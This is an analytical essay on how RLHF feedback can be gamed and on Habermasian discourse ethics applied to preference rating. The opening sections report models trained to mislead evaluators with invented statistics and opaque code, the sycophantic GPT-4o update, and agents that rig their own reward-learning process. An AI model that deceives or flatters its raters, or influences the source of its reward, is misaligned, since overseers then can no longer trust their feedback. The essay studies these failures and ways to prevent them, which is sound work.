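Raters can also favour a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to exploit this during training. In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

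| Task, and what training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, a reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, a reward model for general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

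RLHF barely improved the models at either task, but evaluators approved wrong outputs more often afterward. The rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions, with the task-specific reward model, and by 18.3 points on programming. On those reading questions, evaluators did worse than chance. They were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before RLHF.

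Their comments help explain the result. The trained reading model invented plausible statistics and quotations and stuck to one line of argument, while the untrained model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs passed.

The main challenge comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have detected correct answers, so the model could only become more persuasive.

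Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences using a newer model. They gave the full story to both this model and the reward model, and let the newer model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the cuts to the story but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the task-specific version, which produced the 24.1 points, or the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problems. They also did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

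*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates real raters, who have no time to check long documents. The point about raters is reasonable, and many real labels probably come from people who haven't checked. But the original paper had presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning the cuts or the hidden passage, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

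The experiment is still useful evidence of what training does when the reward can't detect the truth. But it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF ends up there, and the 24.1 points shouldn't be taken as a typical effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an effect in the same direction. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, while a shopping assistant produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

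### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involved ordinary users rather than paid raters. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

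OpenAI's GPT‑4o update combined a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with several other changes. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it alone. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

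Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had just been trained to earn. If the update had become better at earning approval without becoming more useful, a test that measured approval would still have shown an improvement. The only warning came from the expert testers, who were judging something other than approval.

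It is unclear how much of the shift came from the ratings. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with and without them, and it suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the shift worse. That is plausible, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found across 14 models that placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training.

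### A learner that cannot move its own target

A stricter standard would require that a system gain nothing by influencing the people who teach it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) states this standard precisely for an agent that learns what to aim for while it acts.

In their example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to do well in. The mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", so a child who wants the highest score asks the mother. The child learns nothing by asking, because the choice of parent already determined the answer.

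Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the goal that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same whatever the agent does:

Σ P(h | π) · R̄(h) is the same for every policy π

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and R̄(h) is the average reward function that the process assigns after that history. The agent may still find out which goal is correct, but it can't change how likely each goal is to turn out correct.

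A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the right goal, so the agent's actions can reveal the goal but not change it. This is the stronger condition, as three versions of the family show.

| What the parents would say | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | No | No |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Yes | No |
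| Always the same as each other | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the child can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents happen to disagree, that choice still decides the goal. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent must win a chess match as White or as Black, and the agent can secretly swap the two goals while keeping its pieces. The odds stay even, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps the goals, because it then needs the other side to win, and losing a match is much easier than winning one.

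Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 9 points is better than 1. If the child knows that both parents would say "doctor", the best plan is not to ask, because while the question stays open, the child gives each career half the weight and can expect about 5 points by heading for the bank.

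As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the agent's goal to something it can't affect. For example, an agent told to follow instructions that somebody will put in an envelope in an hour can write them itself, which it can't do if they were put there an hour ago. It also gains nothing by tampering if its goal is to follow the instructions the person would have written if the agent had never been switched on.

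### Whether RLHF could meet the standard

Ordinary RLHF trivially meets both conditions during a single round of optimisation. Raters have already given their labels and the reward model is complete, so nothing the language model writes can change the goal.

The conditions for an uninfluenceable process prevent an agent from changing what it is rewarded for, but they don't ensure that the reward was right to begin with. If the finished reward model gives flattering answers high scores, training will produce flattery, and the process will still count as uninfluenceable. The labels used to train the reward model may also be biased because an earlier version of the model flattered the raters in the answers they were judging.

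Once developers collect new labels on the trained model's answers, the guarantee fails even on its own terms. The model's answers in one round affect what raters see in the next, and possibly what they come to expect. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a model can influence the preference data used to align it in ways that amplify unwanted biases. Live feedback from users is open to the same kind of influence.

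A process can be riggable without the model exploiting it on purpose. Standard training scores each answer with the current reward model and does not reward influencing the next round's raters. The drift in the opening example can happen without the model planning for later rounds. A system that optimised over many rounds, or over a long relationship with one user, would have an incentive to influence the people who rate it. That incentive matters more under definitions of manipulation that require intent.

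Developers could avoid the problem by collecting every label before training starts. But then they couldn't correct mistakes that appear only later, and correcting mistakes is a large part of why they keep people involved. Armstrong and colleagues concede that any process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A partial compromise is to ask raters what they want from an answer before they see one. Somebody still has to judge whether the answer meets those criteria, though, and the answer can influence that judgment.

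### More time and more evidence

The obvious remedy for rushed raters is more time. The questions in the reading task were answerable, since the answer key came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the raters' time limit, so their experiment can't show how much an extra ten minutes would help.

Giving the judge more evidence has better support. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues suggests the same, although they gave the full story to a reward model rather than to people and also changed the language model.

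Both remedies work only when there is something to check. A rater with the source document open can find an invented quotation. But if she prefers a warm reply about her marriage to a blunt one, another half hour comparing them may not change her preference.

### Help from AI

An AI assistant can check more than a person has time to. It can break a task into steps, write test cases or criticise an answer, and two models can debate in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues list all of these methods, but note that most studies don't test them on misleading errors.

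The assistant then also influences the rater. If 40 of 100 answers are wrong, we could compare raters who work alone with raters who read an AI's criticism first.

| | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 24 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 30 |
| Raters with an AI critic | 12 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 30 |

The critic halves the number of wrong answers that raters accept, but it also leads them to reject more correct ones, so their total number of errors doesn't change. A study that reported only the accepted wrong answers would make the critic look like a success. To measure the critic's influence, a developer could plant false criticisms of correct answers and count how often raters believe the criticisms.

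Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the bias towards agreement either. Shapira and colleagues see their results as supporting supervision by explicit rules or AI, which might avoid raters' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played down those values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

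A more targeted use of AI is to detect replies that agree with the user and subtract a penalty from their reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for each prompt, the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy is λ · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/λ) among agreeing and correcting replies. In the opening example the penalty is 0.20, which equals the gap that the raters' lean created, and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had.

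The penalty applies only to prompts with a false belief, so someone has to identify those prompts. It also depends on a detector that can distinguish neutrality from tactful endorsement, and training will favour any endorsement the detector misses. Detectors can fail badly. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had almost perfectly identified faulty programs in a model trained to write them on purpose, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

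### Feedback after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that immediate ratings depend on what a person expects to happen, and that a chatbot can inflate those expectations. For example, a shopper may be delighted with a chatbot's advice about a television, then disappointed when the television arrives. If people rate the advice after they learn the outcome, raising false hopes no longer improves the rating.

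Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and risky if the advice is bad, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A user picks a product after talking to the chatbot, a model generates the likely result, and the judge sees that result before choosing the better conversation. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't directly improve the result through what it says, because the simulator doesn't read the conversation.

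In one study, 200 people shopped with a chatbot for items that had to meet a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot right after the conversation and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
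| Usefulness of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on quick ratings. People liked the two chatbots about equally when the conversation ended, even though one left most of its users with regrets.

The study tests the finished chatbots on people but trained them on labels from an AI judge. The setting also suits the method unusually well, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. By contrast, someone who left a job on a chatbot's advice can't see how staying would have turned out, and may defend the decision because she made it. Advice can also change what a person wants, which could influence even a later rating. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should catch advice people come to regret, but it could also reward a model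 for making them dependent on it.

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, it needs a way to detect when approval and quality diverge. It could have a separate group judge a sample of answers from each round slowly, with sources and without AI help, and compare their judgments with the ordinary labels. If ordinary approval rises from 70% to 80% while careful approval falls from 60% to 58%, the model is getting better at winning over raters but not at the task. The developer has to keep the careful judgments out of training, because a model trained on them will start to learn what wins over careful raters too.

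## What discourse ethics requires, and whether rating is communication

A developer can pay raters a flat wage, randomise the order of the answers and remove compliments from them, and still have no account of what an uninfluenced judgment would be. Discourse ethics, which the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) developed with his colleague Karl-Otto Apel, offers one. It holds that an agreement is justified if people could reach it by giving each other reasons, with nobody excluded, silenced, deceived or pressured.

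### Communicative and strategic action

In communicative action, people cooperate because they freely agree that what they are doing is reasonable. In strategic action, one person gets another to cooperate by appealing to what the other person wants or fears.

Suppose a manager wants raters to mark down long answers. She could explain that users stop reading them halfway, hear a rater object that medical questions need detail, and change the rule if the objection is good. Or she could pay two cents extra for every label that favours the shorter answer. The raters may comply either way, but the bonus would work just as well even if they all thought the rule was foolish.

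For Habermas, strategic action can be open. In a market, for example, everyone knows that everyone else is pursuing their own goals. Susser and colleagues count an open offer of overtime pay as persuasion, but on his account it is strategic, though not deceptive. A speaker deceives others when she lets them believe that she wants to reach an understanding with them while she is pursuing some other end.

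Habermas also argued that strategic action depends on communicative action, since a lie works only on people who expect the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports that most commentators think he failed to prove this. Critics also object that he treats strategic actors as selfish, when people can act strategically on behalf of others. For example, a rater might exaggerate her labels to make a model fairer. The distinction between strategic and communicative action is useful without either claim.

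### Truth, rightness and sincerity

On Habermas's account, anyone who speaks to reach an understanding makes three claims: that what she says is true, that it is right or appropriate to say it, and that she means it. Suppose a rater tells a colleague, "Mark answer A down, because that dose could kill someone." The colleague could dispute the truth of her claim by citing a reference book, question whether raters are allowed to advise each other, or doubt her sincerity because she approved an answer with the same dose yesterday.

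Usually nobody raises such a challenge. When somebody does, the speakers can switch to discourse, Habermas's word for argument in which people try to convince each other of a disputed claim by giving reasons. Discourse can test truth and rightness but not sincerity, because a further assurance is no more trustworthy than the original one. To judge sincerity, we have to compare what a person says with what she does, as we would with a son who claims to care about his parents but ignores them.

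### The universalisation principle

Under Habermas's discourse principle, set out in *Communicative Ethics* (1998), a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could agree to it in a practical discourse. His universalisation principle applies this to moral norms, which are valid if everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects that general observance of the norm would have for each person's interests and values.

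Kant asked each person to test a rule alone, by considering whether it could become a universal law. Habermas doubts that anyone in a society where people live very differently can imagine everyone else's situation well enough to do this, so he requires an actual discussion.

The agreement also has to rest on reasons that all sides accept, not just on a bargain that suits each of them. Apel's essay in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr, 1990) gives the example of mafia members who settle their conflicts by agreeing on a shared goal, such as trading drugs undisturbed, at other people's expense. A data vendor and its raters could similarly agree to choose the longer answer every time. The raters would finish early and the vendor would meet its quota, but the people who later use the model would be worse off. The rule fails the universalisation principle even though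 it suits both the vendor and the raters.

Habermas at first hoped to derive the principle logically from the rules of argument. Hardly any of his followers or critics think the derivation works, and he later presented the principle as a hypothesis. Apel, more ambitiously, held that anyone who argues against the equal standing of other arguers contradicts herself, because by arguing she already asks them to judge her claim as equals. This seems fair for people arguing in earnest, but it's less clear that they remain committed to others' equal standing once they stop arguing.

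### The four presuppositions

Habermas lists four things that people must presuppose if they take an argument seriously. Most correspond to rules of discourse that he borrowed from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. The rule about sincerity belongs to a separate set of procedural norms.

| Presupposition | What arguers assume | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The discussion shuts out nobody who could make a relevant contribution | Anyone able to speak and act may take part |
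| Equal voice | Everyone has the same chance to contribute | Anyone may question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs |
| Sincerity | Participants mean what they say | Speakers assert only what they believe |
| Absence of coercion | Only the better reasons lead people to say yes or no | No internal or external coercion may stop a speaker from using these rights |

In the early 1970s Habermas called these conditions the "ideal speech situation". The phrase suggests a state that real discussions could approach, and he still wrote in those terms in the 1990s. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that he came to find this too reified, because it turned an assumption into a thing. He then described the presuppositions as counterfactual. People can't argue without making them, but real discussions rarely meet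 them, and nobody can certify that one has. Certifying full inclusion, for example, would require knowing every relevant point that absent people might have raised.

People use the presuppositions to detect violations. They may treat an outcome as reasonable if they have looked for exclusion, suppressed arguments, manipulation and self-deception and found nothing obvious. If a group of raters agrees on a guideline and a leaked message then reveals that their manager had told two of them to keep quiet, the agreement can no longer be treated as reasonable. Without such a discovery, it stands provisionally. Invariance tests have the same asymmetry, since failing one reveals a problem but passing one doesn't prove there is none.

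On this reading it makes no sense to score a discussion as 80% of the way to ideal speech. Apel is more willing to talk of approximation and calls the ideal a regulative idea, something people can strive towards but never fully realise. He also insists that free discussion needs an authority to protect it, such as a court or just a chairperson. He thinks groups that abolish all such roles in the name of freedom tend to end up under a charismatic leader. A moderator who keeps order among raters therefore does not coerce them merely by having some power over them.

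### Whether the ideal hides power

Michel Foucault, Jacques Derrida and Richard Rorty all attacked this picture of reason. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they argued that reason is the product of a particular history and culture, and that supposedly universal standards are projections of power. The history behind Habermas's ideal gives these criticisms some support. He first developed it by studying the coffee houses and salons of early modern Europe, whose members were almost all educated men with property. He acknowledged this, and after criticism from the philosopher Nancy Fraser he conceded that a society may contain many overlapping publics.

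Habermas replied to such critics that reason includes more than the technical control they rightly distrust, because people also use it to understand each other. Apel's argument about self-contradiction also applies, since someone who argues that all argument is disguised power presumably wants readers to accept this because it's true. The complaint about coffee houses relies on the presupposition of inclusion, since leaving out women and workers was a fault only if they should have had a say.

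These replies work better against visible exclusion than against power that has shaped what people regard as a good reason. Imagine raters who have spent a year applying a company's guidelines and now feel that cautious answers are better. They debate a new rule freely and sincerely, and vote unanimously for more caution. Nobody threatened them or kept anyone out, so someone checking for violations would find none. Habermas's conditions cover self-deception and internal coercion, but they don't provide a way to detect either. Inviting people who have never seen the guidelines would help, although they would bring their own habits.

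Cook (2001) raises a more practical worry in *The Talking Cure in Habermas's Republic* that only a far more democratic society would give all citizens a real opportunity to debate what affects them. Habermas could accept this as a description and still use the presuppositions to say what is wrong with existing debates.

### Whether consensus is the right aim

People disagree about jokes, religion and how blunt a friend should be, and pressure to agree could silence a minority as effectively as a bonus for matching the majority. Habermas answers part of this objection well. He expects universal agreement only on claims about facts and on moral obligations. Reasons about how to live well depend on people's histories and traditions, so he doesn't expect them to convince everyone. A discussion that ends in disagreement can also be reasonable if nobody finds a serious violation in how it was conducted.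 People can reasonably go on disagreeing about much of what raters judge, such as warmth or length.

The objection has more force for moral rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a dilemma raised by the philosopher McMahon. If a norm becomes valid only through a joint verdict, each participant has to wait for the others before judging, so nobody has a reason to judge first. If everyone judges alone and the verdicts merely coincide, the discussion seems unnecessary. The dilemma would disappear if agreement were just good evidence that a norm is sound, but Habermas can't easily accept that, because he holds that the rightness of a moral norm consists in its being acceptable to everyone under ideal conditions. A developer can avoid the dilemma by treating agreement after open discussion as a sign that a rule is defensible, without taking a position on what makes rules right.

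### The case that rating is not discourse

The norms of discourse may not apply to preference labels. The argument is that rating isn't discourse, because discourse is an exchange of reasons that anyone can challenge, whereas a rater records a choice and receives money for it. Money coordinates people through their interests rather than through reasons.

The argument's definition of discourse is sound, since it is Habermas's own. But he didn't think all communication is discourse. In ordinary communicative action, people accept a claim without demanding reasons because they presume the speaker could give some, as when a colleague mentions that the office closes at six. Rating might resemble this, so proving that rating isn't discourse wouldn't show whether it is strategic.

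The description of the rater fits a contractor paid to click A or B, but not an unpaid ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up. The user's click is still no closer to discourse than the contractor's, because nobody answers either of them, so the lack of a reply seems to matter more than the payment.

Habermas's theory of society gives some support to the claim about money. He describes markets and bureaucracies as systems in which money and power coordinate people without their having to reach an understanding. Prices, for instance, determine who gets goods without any debate about who deserves them. The sociologist Hans Joas objected that every sphere of life contains many types of action. This seems right, since hospitals pay doctors, but two doctors can still argue honestly about a diagnosis.

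If a rater earns the same whichever answer she picks, the pay explains why she does the work but not why she prefers one answer over another, so she can still choose on the merits. If she gets a bonus for matching the majority, the money may also explain her choice.

### Whether a label makes a claim

One could argue that discourse ethics applies to rating because a label is itself a claim. A rater who chooses B over A asserts that B is better, and she can be wrong or dishonest about that, as she could in conversation. What she is claiming depends on the question she was asked.

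| Question on the screen | What the label mainly claims | How someone could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer gives the correct dose? | Truth | Check a medical reference |
| Which answer should a chatbot give? | Rightness | Argue about whether those affected could accept the rule behind it |
| Which answer do you prefer? | Sincerity | See what she chooses on other occasions |

If raters are asked only "Which is better?", nobody can tell from a click which claim a rater was making. This is a serious problem for Habermas, who thinks we understand an utterance when we know what kinds of reasons would support it.

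The developer also doesn't respond to a label as a hearer responds to a claim. A hearer accepts or rejects a claim in light of the reasons the speaker could give, while a reward model fits a label in the same way whether the rater had an excellent reason or none. Habermas criticised a similar attitude in politics, which he called decisionism, for treating people's preferences as brute facts for leaders to add up or choose between, with no room for argument to change them. Theodor Adorno, in *Opinion Research and Publicness*, saw opinion polling as methodologically close to market research, and preference collection has much in common with both.

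A rater may therefore be making a claim with a label that the developer later treats as a data point. Voting is similar in some ways, since a ballot contains no reasons. Apel nevertheless regards majority decisions in a democracy as more than arbitrary because public debate comes before them, whereas most raters choose their labels without such debate.

### Asking raters for their reasons

Developers could ask raters to explain their choices, and Lambert cites research on training models from feedback in ordinary language. Explanations can reveal errors that the choices alone don't. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 40 of those 70 say they chose it because it cites a study. Someone then checks and finds that the study doesn't exist. If 30 of the 40 change their minds when told, raters now prefer B by 60 to 40. A developer who had collected only the original choices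 would have rewarded the model for citing an invented study.

The improvement in this example came from the reply, and A would have stayed in the lead if nobody had read the comments. Written reasons make discourse possible, but it takes place only if someone can question them and the rater can answer. Whoever replies to raters can also mislead them, and a rater who had no opinion may invent a reason to fill in the form.

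### Discussing the criteria instead of each click

It is more realistic for people to discuss the criteria, and for raters then to apply them on their own, than to debate every one of a million labels. *Value Imprint* (2024) suggests how this could work. To classify the human values in 6,501 preferences from an Anthropic dataset, five researchers held several rounds of discussion and agreed on how to resolve discrepancies. All five then coded the same 200 preferences independently and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

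This shows that discussion and independent judgment can be combined, but not that the discussion was fair, because five people who defer to the loudest of them could also score 0.85. The researchers were also describing values in a text, not deciding how a chatbot should behave. Habermas's principles require that decision to have the agreement of everyone it affects, including users who never rate anything. Since they can't all take part, some people have to speak for others. Habermas allows this, but critics reply that his method hardly differs from Kant's once a few people are imagining everyone else's views.

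Who takes part in setting the criteria is therefore crucial. Lodoen and Orchard mention a project that used a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts. Such a group may apply a standard very well, but it's a poor choice for setting one, because selecting annotators for that agreement removes the people most likely to object.

Agreement on the criteria doesn't settle every case either. Habermas accepts that how a norm applies to a particular situation is a separate question that can need its own argument. People who agree that answers should respect the user's autonomy can still disagree about what to say when a user asks for help with an extreme diet. If raters have no way to dispute how the rule applies, someone else decides these cases without them.

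### Whether the norms apply anyway

Clicking on an answer isn't discourse, but the norms of discourse may still be relevant to it. Habermas gives some support to sceptics who think they aren't, because he writes that the rules of argument govern the exchange of arguments and don't directly affect what people do outside it. A contractor who rates answers in silence therefore hasn't broken any of these rules.

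Apel denies that this exempts anyone from justifying their claims. He holds that people can justify a disputed claim only through argument, wherever the dispute arose. This seems correct for the claims that developers base on labels. A blood sample isn't an argument, but a doctor who draws a conclusion from it has to answer questions about how the laboratory handled it. Similarly, a company that says its model reflects what people value has made a claim, and others can ask whose labels it used, who wrote the criteria and who had a chance to object.

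The company's obligations depend on the raters' role. If it claims only that its model follows company policy, labels that match the policy support that claim, even if the raters had no voice in writing the policy. The company would still have to defend the policy to the people it affects. If it presents the labels as the verdict of a representative group with authority to decide, it needs much more, because if the members didn't hear each other's reasons, the labels only add up their separate opinions. The norms of discourse therefore apply to rating indirectly, through the claims developers base on the ratings.

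### Whether the model can be a party

The answers a rater reads look like contributions to a conversation, since they make assertions, recommend actions and often express concern. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) argues that a language model is nevertheless not a participant in Habermas's sense. Its statements about facts come from the texts it learned from, not from experience of the world. It is not a peer in the social relationships that make a remark appropriate, and it has no inner states for its expressions of feeling to match. Monti adds that a model can't question and revise the guidelines its developers impose. He calls such systems "linguistic machines", which perform communication without being communicative agents.

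Parts of Monti's argument are open to dispute. Models can now search for sources and run code, so some of their factual claims rest on more than their training texts. Whether they have inner states is contested, and Monti gives little argument for his answer. His point about reciprocity is harder to answer. A user may get a chatbot to agree that a rule is unjust, but its developer still decides whether the rule changes.

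Even if Monti is right, a model's sincerity can be tested, because Habermas's test is based on conduct. If a model praises an essay when the user claims to have written it and criticises the same essay when the user claims to dislike it, its praise fails the test, whether or not the model has inner states. Sycophancy is this kind of failure, and a rater who sees only one answer to one prompt can't detect it, because she would need to see what the model tells other people.

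Monti's larger worry is that chatbots may change the language in which people evaluate things. He borrows the idea of value capture from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Value capture happens when people with richer values come to reason mainly from an institution's explicit and usually simplified version of them. Monti thinks chatbots could cause value capture more subtly than a score or ranking does, because they adapt their wording to each user. He offers no experiments, so the size of the effect is unknown. If it is real, raters who have used chatbots for years may judge a new model partly by standards they picked up from older ones, sincerely and without feeling any pressure.

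Explanations would help somewhat. Monti suggests that a chatbot could show which training sources most influenced a statement, and how, instead of generating another plausible paragraph about itself. This would give raters something to check, but it wouldn't make the model answerable for what it says. Raters who want to challenge the reasons behind an answer, or the rule that produced it, have to be able to reach the people who trained the model.

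## Turning the conditions of discourse into data-collection requirements

A developer can use Habermas's four presuppositions to find violations in a rating task, just as one can in a discussion, but not to certify that there are none. The table restates each presupposition as a requirement, with a test that the task could fail.

| Presupposition | Requirement | Test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
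| Inclusion | Define the population the raters stand for, and publish how many people refused or dropped out | Compare the raters with that population, and count refusals by group | The opinions of those who refused, and people outside the population whom the model affects |
| Equal voice | Publish how much each rater counts, and let raters contest the criteria | Recompute the result without each rater or group, and log every objection with its reply | Influence through eloquence or confidence, and objections that nobody thought to raise |
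| Sincerity | Pay the same for every answer, and let raters abstain | Check the payment records, and see whether raters use the option to abstain | Whether a rater means what she records |
| Absence of coercion | Let raters refuse an item or leave without penalty, and tell them what the labels are for | Compare the later work offers of raters who did and didn't refuse, and quiz raters on the purpose | Raters' need for money, and habits of judgment they picked up from the employer |

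### Applying the tests

The refusal rate shows how far the labels could be from the preferences of everyone invited. Suppose a developer invites 1,000 people, 300 take part and 60% of those prefer answer A. A's share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 18%, if everyone who refused would have chosen B, to 88%, if they would all have chosen A. Neither extreme is likely, but to narrow the range the developer has to assume that people who refused would have answered like participants of the same age, education and so on.

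Unequal weighting of raters is easier to find. Suppose ten raters label 1,000 pairs each and another 90 label 50 each. The first ten supply 69% of the labels, so a reward model trained on all the labels mostly reflects their preferences. The developer can cap the number of labels per person or give each person the same total weight.

Giving people equal weight doesn't guarantee them equal influence when they discuss a question together. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents, each representing a simulated person, divided a budget between four AI safety priorities. Every agent sent one message per round, but the final budget was still closer to a person's wishes if their agent was told to write longer messages or cooperate less, or if it spoke later in the round. These effects may be larger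 or smaller among human raters, but they show that equal turns don't ensure equal influence.

Flat pay removes one reason to misreport, but it can't show that a rater is sincere. Letting raters abstain helps those who are undecided. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of answers while choosing between them, and found that raters who disagreed with each other were more likely to go back and forth at least twice. The paper interprets this as indecision. If such a rater has to pick A or B, her label looks as firm as anyone else's. Asking for reasons makes this worse, because she then has to justify a preference she doesn't have. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) avoided this in a sentiment study by letting people call a sentence neutral.

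To test whether raters are free to refuse, a developer can look at what happens to those who do. If 80% of raters who never skipped a disturbing item got another contract, compared with 60% of equally accurate raters who skipped some, refusing probably carries a penalty. A refusal rate of zero may mean that raters are afraid to refuse. And a rater with no other income may not be able to afford to leave, even if her employer would never punish her for it.

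### The Discourse Quality Index

Political scientists have tried to measure Habermas's ideals for over twenty years. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) to score speeches in parliament. Coders look for speeches that propose what should or shouldn't be done, and give each one seven codes. Four cover whether the speaker could talk without interruption, how fully she justified her proposal, whether she appealed to the common good, and whether she offered a compromise. The other three cover her respect for the groups a policy would help, for other people's demands, and for counterarguments.

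A developer could apply the code for justification, which runs from 0 to 3, to raters' written comments. A rater who writes only that response A is better would get 0. If she writes that A mentions the side effects, she would get 1, because she gives a reason without connecting it to her conclusion. If she adds that someone choosing a treatment needs to know the side effects, she would get 2. A second complete reason would raise her score to 3.

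Two of the index's creators tested it on 56 speeches from a 1998 House of Commons debate. Working separately, they agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. This figure slightly overstates their agreement, because 168 of the judgments were on points where every speech got the same code. For example, no speaker complained of an interruption. Without those judgments, agreement was about 87%. On the level of justification, it was 73%.

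The index covers little of what a developer would need to check. Steenbergen and colleagues left out sincerity because nobody can observe a speaker's true preferences, and guessing at them could add systematic error. They also left out inclusion, because an election has already decided who sits in parliament, and measured coercion only by interruptions. A group of raters could therefore score well by exchanging polite, detailed reasons even if their manager had threatened to fire anyone who reached the wrong conclusion.

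Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers have found no threshold that separates high from low quality. A developer could use the DQI to compare two discussions, but not to show that either was good enough. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) add that the DQI has no standard procedure for combining its codes into one score. They had a language model write new scoring schemes, which several models then applied to 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. The models agreed more when the scheme was based on meeting transcripts than when it was based on theory. Scores from all the schemes correlated about equally well with a separate judgment of quality, which also came from a language model but was checked by people. The researchers acknowledge that agreement between models doesn't establish validity.

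Researchers have also used the DQI to test ways of improving discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 people in groups of three discuss a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the DQI than the control group and 0.27 higher than groups that had answered in writing. Most of the benefit was in groups whose members disagreed.

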